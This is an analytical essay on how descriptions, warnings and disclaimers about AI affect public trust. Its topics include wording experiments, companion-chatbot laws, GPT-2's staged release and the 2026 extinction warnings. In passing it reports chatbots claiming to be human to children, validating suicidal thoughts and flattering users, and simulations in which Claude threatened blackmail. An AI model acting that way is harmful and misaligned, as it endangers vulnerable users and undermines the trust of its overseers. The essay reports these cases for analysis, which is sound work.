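People could not tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with 70.7% of the right answers and 79.7% of the wrong ones, a gap that may be due to chance (*p* = 0.056). They did notice contradictions, agreeing with 85.2% of consistent answers and 62.3% of inconsistent ones.

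The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Its viewers accepted 57.1% of inconsistent answers, compared with about 64% in the other groups (estimated from the averages). They also accepted slightly more of the consistent answers (87.3%, against about 84%), so their overall reliance barely changed. In the experiments by Bo and colleagues, by contrast, disclaimers often made people indiscriminately cautious.

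Rejecting inconsistent answers only helps if they are usually wrong, so this may not be better calibrated trust. Suppose people can't tell whether an inconsistent answer is right, and choose the other option whenever they reject it. If they accept a share *a* of these answers, and a share *q* of the answers are right, their score is *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

| Share of inconsistent answers that are right | Score when accepting 64% | Score when accepting 57% |
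|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 47% |
| 50%, as in the experiment | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% | 53% |

The extra scepticism would therefore not have helped people in this experiment unless they were also better at spotting which inconsistent answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the machine video improved this ability. They left it out of their main analysis because they had picked questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction may well be a useful sign of error. But the machine video did not visibly protect people against false answers that were consistent, which are the main thing the word "autocomplete" should warn people about.

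The videos may have affected reliance too little for the experiment to detect. People who thought language models had greater cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, and each extra point on the scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreement. The companion video raised ratings of these capacities by roughly half a point. If the belief caused the agreement, that rise would increase agreement only from 75.5% to about 77%.

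Using Theta may have changed beliefs about as much as the companion video did. Among people who saw that video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities before answering the questions averaged 5.83, and those who rated them afterwards averaged 5.41. The tool group showed a similar fall. This evidence is weaker because ratings did not clearly change across the four groups together.

The experiment also excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week. Frequent users have more opportunities to rely on a bad answer, and a five-minute video may affect them less.

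### The same articles with different verbs

The three videos differed in their claims about AI as well as their wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the wording. They edited published articles about language models, and about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products, to make two versions of each, one that used anthropomorphic, or human-like, language and one that avoided it.

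The first version of an article on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The second version replaced that phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers replaced verbs such as "think" and also reworded sentences so that people, rather than the AI, were responsible for the action. For example, "the model performs a task" could become "the model is used to perform a task".

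Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans each read seven or eight pages of one version. (Another 97 read more alarming articles.) Before and after reading, they answered questions that gave 13 measures of their views on who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether it is good for society. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the conclusion that wording had no effect. The exception, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

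An ordinary significance test could not have supported that conclusion, because a high *p*-value may mean either that there is no effect or that there is too little data to find one. The researchers instead used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF₀₁ = probability of the results if wording has no effect / probability of the results if it has some effect

A value of 7 means the results were seven times as probable under the first hypothesis. The researchers treated values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values above 10 as strong evidence. Values between ⅓ and 3 were inconclusive.

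| Opinion | BF₀₁, both technologies combined |
|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | 7.1 |
| AI will replace human workers (six questions combined) | 9.2 |
| The AI system itself is responsible for harm | 7.3 |
| Safety testing works | 8.0 |
| AI is good for society | 8.2 |

How far this should change someone's mind depends on what they thought before. On the question of control, a person who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 7.1/8.1 = 88% confident that wording has no effect. A person who was 80% sure that wording mattered should now be 64% confident that it has no effect, because multiplying their initial odds of 1 to 4 for "no effect" by 7.1 gives about 1.8 to 1.

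The result also depends on how large "some effect" is assumed to be. Hou and colleagues assumed a bell curve of possible effects centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from no effect. For articles about language models, halving the assumed spread cut the Bayes factor on AI's value to society from 6.6 to 3.4. On the question of control, the Bayes factor for these articles was only 1.9 even with the original assumption. The experiment therefore provides good evidence against a large immediate effect, but a small one remains possible.

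A single reading also cannot test Bender and Inie's worry about people hearing human-like descriptions of AI everywhere. Almost 89% of the participants had used a chatbot, and most had probably heard many times that AI "thinks" and "learns", so eight carefully worded pages were unlikely to undo that. A small change from each article might still add up over years, and would matter if it reached millions of people.

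Bender and Inie had already worked on a similar test, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). In it, 954 people read descriptions of fictional AI products, some with human-like wording and some without. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust a product. The type of product and the kind of human trait described seemed to matter more, so some human-like phrases may still affect trust in some products.

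### What alarming articles changed

The 97 people in the last group of Hou and colleagues' experiment read openly frightening material. It included a white paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as he left Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened blackmail. According to one passage, AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

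These articles clearly changed two of the 13 measures. People thought AI was worse for society than they had before and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. The average changes below are on five-point scales.

| Articles | Worry about losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
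| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Alarming articles | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The first column shows that worry about control fell even among people who read the alarming articles. This may not mean that the articles calmed them, because the questions asked after the reading covered more extreme possibilities, such as humans being unable to turn AI off, and people may have found these less likely. Every group got the same questions, so comparing the rows is more informative, although the researchers tested only the differences between human-like and plain wording. Worry fell least among readers of the alarming articles and most among those who read about recommendation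 systems. The topic of the articles made a difference of about 0.4 points, and the wording about 0.1.

The alarming articles did not clearly change opinions on jobs or on who is to blame for harm. The experiment can't show whether the articles made people better informed, because nobody knows exactly how much confidence safety testing deserves.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, to test whether they would pick up human-like wording from what they had read. Participants who had read articles describing language models in human-like terms did not use more of this wording than those who had read the plain articles (BF₀₁ = 18). The researchers say there is strong evidence that the alarming articles increased such wording, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by their own standard.

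### The comparisons people choose for themselves

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and collected almost 12,000 usable answers (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They sorted most of these into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). About 2% of people compared AI to a friend, 1% to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

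The researchers used language models to score each answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For example, to judge whether "AI is a teacher" treats AI as human, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher". These scores are rough. The method rated "Like an imaginary friend" as cold, but gave a positive warmth score to an answer that called AI a computer that predicts the next word and understands nothing.

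Over the period, answers to the metaphor survey became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, but 8% less competent. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, average ratings of language models' cognitive capacities also fell, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. Both falls came while the models were improving, although the second may be partly due to a different way of choosing participants. The metaphor survey doesn't seem to have been repeated in 2026, so we don't know which comparisons people would make now.

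The comparisons help predict how much people trust AI. Age, sex, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust between people. Adding the type of comparison and the three scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI in future, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as how much someone used AI, while human-likeness predicted it less well.

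In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, trust in AI seemed to go with whether people's comparisons made it sound helpful and knowledgeable, more than with whether they made it sound human. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, while those who compared it to a library tended to trust it more. Women and non-binary people chose more human-like comparisons than men but trusted AI less. Cheng and colleagues suggest it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. Their survey can't show that changing the metaphor would change anyone's trust, because people who already trust AI may choose more favorable comparisons.

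### Claims matter more than verbs

The experiments' results are consistent with each other if people respond mainly to the claims in a message about AI. "The model answers" and "the model outputs an answer" give a reader almost the same information about what will appear on the screen, whereas the companion video and the alarming articles made claims that many people had not already accepted.

Other experiments support this explanation. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI that could govern itself, feel, do both or do neither. Describing the AI as able to feel did more than describing it as self-governing to make people see a mind in it and care about how others treat AI, but it did less to make AI seem threatening. Neither description consistently changed which policies people supported,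 so changing what people believe about AI does not necessarily change their political opinions.

Describing an AI as having human-like traits can even reduce reliance on it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI's help with writing when the researchers presented it as having values. One possible reason is that writers who expect an assistant to have opinions watch for them in its suggestions.

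How a chatbot behaves is separate from how people describe it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied how warm and competent the model itself seemed, and both qualities affected trust. A company might therefore raise trust by making its chatbot friendlier, even if every newspaper called it a probabilistic system.

People's existing expectations can also weaken the effect of descriptions that play down AI. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) reports a placebo experiment in which people expected an AI system to help them even after reading a negative description of it. They performed better when they thought it was helping them.

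People may keep using AI even if they think poorly of it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted AI less than human experts and complained about its invented facts and bad mathematics. But they relied on it more, partly because it was always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Telling that student again that chatbots are bad at mathematics would probably change little, but showing them how to check an answer without help might be useful.

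## Reminders and disclaimers on chatbots

A warning inside a chatbot is on the screen when a student is stuck at 2 AM and unlikely to watch a video about how language models work. New York and California require companies to tell some or all users that a companion chatbot isn't human, and OpenAI displays a line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Both messages are true, but they have a weakness similar to that of "no tobacco product is safe". People who grow attached to a chatbot usually know that it isn't human, and a warning on every answer doesn't show which answer is wrong.

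### What New York and California require

California defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

| Rule | Who gets the message | How often | What it says |
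|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All users | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | They are not communicating with a human |
| California, since January 2026 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | No set interval | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| California, during 2026 | Users the company knows are under 18 | At least every three hours | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human |
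| California, from July 2027 | Children | Periodically in long conversations | They are interacting with AI, in language suited to a child |

New York's wording comes from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Another New York State Senate bill would have made companies add, in bold capitals, that the chatbot "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted text doesn't include this statement, though news reports and researchers sometimes describe it as the law. The shorter message is easier to defend because people disagree about whether an AI could feel anything, but nobody disputes that a chatbot isn't human.

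These reminders are less frequent than they sound. Users of the companion app Character.AI spent an average of about two hours a day on it, according to *SB 243* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's first companion-chatbot bill. New York would require only one notice for someone who did this in one sitting, and three for someone who chatted for seven hours without stopping.

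Both states changed their approach in 2026. California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September, drops the three-hour reminder for minors (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, companies that allow child users must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. A three-hour reminder would never appear under these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children.

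New York kept its reminders and added a ban, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October. From January 2027, a chatbot may not suggest to anyone under 18 that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Controlling what the chatbot writes makes sense if its messages cause the confusion. Attorneys general from 42 states have complained about chatbots that, in conversations with children, claimed to be real humans and to feel abandoned. A child who receives one such message a minute will have read 180 of them before seeing a notice to the contrary, if the notice appears every three hours.

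The ban may also prohibit harmless pretence. It covers "real or fictional" human characters, so it seems to stop a 16-year-old from asking a chatbot to play Juliet while she rehearses Romeo's lines. She knows the chatbot is pretending because she asked it to.

### The harms behind the laws

The committee's 2025 analysis described several cases. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. A 17-year-old in Texas withdrew from his family, and a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. A Belgian man who was anxious about the climate came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person, and the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The complaint over his death alleges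 that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

Of these cases, only the Belgian one clearly involves the mistake that a reminder could correct. The complaint about Adam Raine concerns what ChatGPT wrote to him, and those replies would have been just as dangerous to someone who always remembered that a machine had written them.

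TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, similarly argued in 2025 that reminders were unnecessary on general-purpose chatbots because people were much less likely to mistake them for humans. The committee replied that the bill was mainly about emotional attachment, and pointed to a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. Her case is a good reason to regulate ChatGPT but a weak reason to require reminders, because she presumably already knew it wasn't human.

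The committee had a better argument for telling people once, at the start, that they are talking to AI. It cited a test in which a customer-service bot agreed to call a patient on behalf of a dermatology office without revealing that it was AI. A patient who answers such a call can't know what is speaking, so the disclosure gives her new information. Someone who has designed a character in a companion app already knows it is AI.

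### The case against frequent reminders

In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. It is an opinion paper that draws on other people's research, although The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI* called it a study. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument in three main parts.

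Studies of people in relationships with chatbots have found that they become strongly attached to their companions despite knowing they are not human. A California legislative committee's 2026 analysis cites similar evidence, quoting a paper by Fraser and colleagues which concludes that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not rule out emotional engagement with it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo then argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they think that, unlike a classmate or colleague, it won't judge them or turn others against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to the listener, so reminding them that the chatbot isn't human might lead them to confide more and become more attached. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* offers some support, noting that human-like traits in counselling chatbots sometimes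 make people disclose less.

Their last concern is that reminders could cause distress. Other researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. A reminder might make an isolated person feel more alone. Campos-Castillo fears that, in the worst case, it might encourage someone to think of death as a way to join the chatbot. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), she mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots and who had both repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community whose members hope to move to alternate realities. She adds that it is unclear whether these ideas led to the risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both, so the cases can't show what a reminder would do.

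The strongest part of the argument against reminders is the evidence that knowing a chatbot isn't human doesn't prevent attachment to it. But this doesn't show that reminders fail, because knowing a fact is different from thinking about it. The worry about distress depends on that difference, since a reminder can sadden people who already know the truth only by making them think about it. Thinking about it might also prompt someone to stop and call a friend, so reminders could easily help some people and hurt others.

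Chen and colleagues' video about next-word prediction hardly changed what people believed about AI minds, so a one-line reminder probably wouldn't either. But the participants were judging the technology in general, so the finding may not apply to people judging a companion they have talked to every night for months.

A direct test would have to separate the two halves of California's old message, "take a break" and "this is not a human". Researchers could randomly assign users of a companion app to see one half, the other, both or neither. After a month, they could compare how long people used the app, how lonely they felt and how often they saw friends. If usage fell only among people told to take a break, legislators could keep that half and drop the other. Researchers would need to watch closely for distress, and might begin with users who weren't already isolated.

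Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on the wording and timing of reminders, not their abolition, and suggest that companies may need to pause them during some conversations. An intense conversation is a bad time to tell a lonely person that the chatbot isn't human, but it may be when someone like the Belgian man most needs to hear it. California already requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Unlike a reminder alone, this gives a person in danger a human to talk to.

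### "AI can make mistakes"

A disclaimer about accuracy has a different purpose. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke doubts that OpenAI's disclaimer is enough to protect people who instinctively treat fluent language as a sign of a mind, though she argues for this and doesn't test it.

To help, a disclaimer has to make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers a share *q* of questions correctly, and a person working alone answers a share *h* correctly, whether or not the chatbot is right. If a disclaimer makes the person reject an extra share *d* of all the chatbot's answers and work those questions out alone, their score changes by

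*d*(1 − *q*)*h* − *dq*(1 − *h*) = *d*(*h* − *q*).

The first term counts the wrong answers the person replaces with right ones, and the second counts the right answers the person replaces with wrong ones. A disclaimer that lowers trust in all the chatbot's answers therefore improves the score only if the person is more accurate than the chatbot. The table assumes the person is right 70% of the time and rejects an extra 10% of answers.

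| Chatbot's accuracy | Change if people reject more of all answers | Change if people reject more wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.0 points | +3.5 points |
| 70% | 0 | +2.1 points |
| 90% | −2.0 points | +0.7 points |

A disclaimer that once helped people can become harmful as chatbots improve, because it may lead them to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. A patient choosing a dose of medicine might sensibly give up several correct answers to avoid one dangerous error.

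Bo and colleagues found that cautious messages often make people reject good advice too, but that a disclaimer can help with logic problems, though not with estimating the number of jellybeans in a jar. This may be because people can check an argument line by line but can't check an estimate by looking at the jar for longer. If so, a general disclaimer works best as a prompt to check, and does little where checking is impossible. The benefit on logic problems might also fade in ordinary use, because people soon stop noticing a sentence that never changes.

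### Showing ten answers instead of one

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question differently each time. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed this variation to 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students. Each participant received one question and saw a single answer from the older model GPT-4, ten answers at once, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour.

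The display had no statistically significant effect on how much people trusted the model, how human it seemed or how much effort the task took. However, a simple comparison with 19 people would reliably detect only effects of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or larger. Most effects of messages on trust and attitudes are far smaller, so the study could have missed a useful benefit. It also measured general trust, not whether people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones.

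The interviews suggest how the display might both help and mislead. Some participants had to work out which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, while Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so the answer is Clarissa. One participant said that a single answer would have been easy to trust, but seeing several different ones suggested the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

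That participant drew the right conclusion, but choosing the most common answer would have been a mistake. In a set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest. If a model is right 80% of the time on a question and each attempt is independent, at least six of ten answers will be right about 97% of the time. If it is right only 20% of the time, the chance is below 1%. Showing more answers therefore helps most where the model is usually right, and can make a frequent error look well established.

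This matters more for recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 often repeated its mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' exam, so ten of its answers might agree and all be wrong. Agreement already reassured some participants in 2024. One saw the same answer about the density of Jupiter ten times and thought the model might be using "a reliable source or database". That was the most common misconception about chatbots in the American poll. Another participant thought varied answers made the model seem more human, since a person asked the same question ten times would also vary their replies.

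### Warnings that fit the task

A company could instead show a warning only where its chatbot often fails. Pictures are an obvious candidate, because Kelly and colleagues found that models often misread them. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone asks a chatbot 800 questions about text and 200 about pictures, and it gets 2% of the text questions and 20% of the picture questions wrong. That makes 16 errors about text and 40 about pictures.

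| Warning | Answers to check | Errors among them | Answers checked per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 1,000 | 56 | About 18 |
| On answers about pictures only | 200 | 40 | 5 |

Hardly anyone will check 1,000 answers, but someone might check 200, especially if one in five turns out to be wrong. The narrower warning misses 16 errors, and people might assume that answers without it are correct, so the company would have to explain that those can be wrong too. It would also have to update the warning whenever a new model changed which answers were likely to be wrong.

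Companion chatbots could also carry more specific warnings. The committee's 2026 analysis reports that psychiatrists have treated patients who became convinced of scientific breakthroughs or government conspiracies after long conversations with chatbots that kept agreeing with them. Telling such a patient that the chatbot isn't human doesn't address the problem, and he may trust it more because he thinks a computer is impartial.

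He doesn't know that chatbots tend to flatter. The committee cites *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which Stanford computer scientists found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. A notice could read: "Chatbots often agree with people who are wrong. Talk this over with someone you trust." This is as short as the reminders the two states require. It gives most readers information they may not have and a step they can take, without telling a lonely person again that their companion isn't human. Someone already convinced of a conspiracy might still ignore it, so it would need the same kind of trial as the reminders.

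## Alarms about AI: GPT-2 in 2019 and the extinction warnings of 2026

AI companies and their staff have given much graver warnings than the line under the chat window saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, and critics still cite that decision when they argue against later warnings. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Both warnings appear to have been sincere, and both came with qualifications that were easy to miss.

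### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and could write a page of coherent prose. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text about half the time. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news stories, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version.

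The announcement was fairly cautious. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build a similar model, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. The announcement did not include the phrase "too dangerous to release", but a Verge headline that November, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), attributed almost exactly those words to the company. Although the article itself was more accurate and explained that OpenAI had feared fake news, spam and disinformation, someone who saw only the headline might have imagined a much worse danger.

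OpenAI was partly responsible for the exaggeration. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the results early, after agreeing to publish on the same day, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, then tried to calm the discussion. The digital rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jeremy Howard, who set out the case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), said researchers had reacted mostly negatively, including by accusing OpenAI of wanting publicity.

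In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while partners studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three largest versions.

| Released in 2019 | Size, compared with the full model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 8% | – |
| May | About a quarter | 6.07 |
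| August | About half | 6.72 |
| November | Full model | 6.91 |

The small gap between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Using four ideologies as examples, partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had also built a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text, but didn't consider it accurate enough to rely on alone.

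The warning was therefore not simply false. OpenAI had said that people could misuse GPT-2, and its partners confirmed this. It had not said how likely misuse was, and apparently few people tried. The delay may have helped, but probably not much. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Some of them had also held their versions back, so the replications don't show what would have happened if everyone had published immediately.

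### The models held back in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of its hacking ability. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company wanted to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Many commentators thought of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* begins by saying that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", so seven years later this inaccurate version of the story had become the standard one.

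According to the same article, the two cases differ because OpenAI had mostly described what people might do with GPT-2, while Anthropic could list what Mythos had done. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous model wrote two in several hundred attempts.

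Outsiders could check only part of this, since 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic had disclosed few of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute had early access, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The tests lacked many of the defences that real systems have, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared succeeding at them to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He thought Mythos was "a big deal" but "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world". Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, said many of his colleagues saw it as roughly what they had expected.

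About two months later, Anthropic added safeguards and put the model on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes this as proof of a familiar trick. He points out that Clark and two other Anthropic founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, helped write the GPT-2 announcement. He argues that they have followed the same routine of "scare, hype, release" ever since.

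The release is weaker evidence of a trick than Marcus suggests. Anthropic had said in April that it meant to make such models widely available once it had developed safeguards, so the release was consistent with the warning. It would count against the company if the safeguards turned out to be trivial, or if nobody had used the two months to repair anything. Marcus is right that Anthropic gained from the publicity, but a company can gain from a true warning as well as a false one. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but that he expected the caution to be justified this time.

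The suspicion extends to restrictions the company did not choose. OpenAI reportedly agreed to a US government request to offer its model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of business customers at first. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the decision, still raises the concern that this amounts to great marketing.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The usual fear about a warning like the one for GPT-2 is that people will ignore the next one, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Researchers have studied this most closely with tornado warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period the warning covers. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can compare how people respond.

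Some results fit the fable. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The study didn't observe whether people took shelter. But after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

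Studies that rely on people's reports of their own actions disagree. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. Those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves, but they did not think false alarms were more common than people in other counties did. If they hadn't noticed the extra false alarms, it is hard to see how these could have made them complacent, unless they reacted unconsciously. Some other difference between the counties may explain the result.

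For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, about 30% of whom lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because cautious people pay more attention to warnings and remember more of the false ones. The survey relied on self-reports, but it does not support the idea that a few false warnings make the public stop listening.

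This evidence should make us less confident that the alarm over GPT-2 weakened later warnings about AI. Critics cited that alarm against the later warnings, but nobody has measured whether this changed what the public believed, and most people who heard about Mythos had probably never heard of GPT-2.

Tornado warnings are also an imperfect guide to warnings about AI. A family that spends half an hour in the basement for nothing loses little, so a forecaster can be wrong three times in four and still give useful advice. Halting AI development would mean giving up far more, so people reasonably want stronger evidence first. People also learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but they may wait most of a decade to learn whether a warning about the next ten years of AI was.

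Suppose someone puts 50% on the view that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, spread evenly over the years, and 50% on the view that it has no chance. If the first view is right, the chance of surviving the first year is 0.9^0.1 = 99%, so after a safe year the person's confidence in that view should fall only to 49.7%. After ten safe years it should still be 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%. Surviving a year or two after a warning is therefore very weak evidence about the risk.

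### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the first stage of training language models, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" and of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

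Coxon's argument was more careful than that phrase. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, also quotes his claim that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while they "express fear privately". If so, they had been understating what they believed, which is the opposite of what Marcus accuses them of.

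The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. On 13 September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI might be needed, while Amodei wanted to control the pace without halting training.

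Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. A similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million, according to paddo, a software developer, who thinks the difference came from current staff confirming what Coxon had said. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

Others suspected a sales pitch. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon denied the warning was a "marketing stunt". He evidently planned the publicity, since the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before his first post. But paddo notes that he left before receiving his first Anthropic shares, and it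 is hard to see how calling for a ban would help sell the company's products.

### How a personal guess can sound like a measurement

Numbers usually make a warning more credible. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by LeClerc and Joslyn in which people trusted and followed weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. A forecaster also has a track record. If it snows on about 70 of every 100 days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of snow, people have good reason to believe her next forecast.

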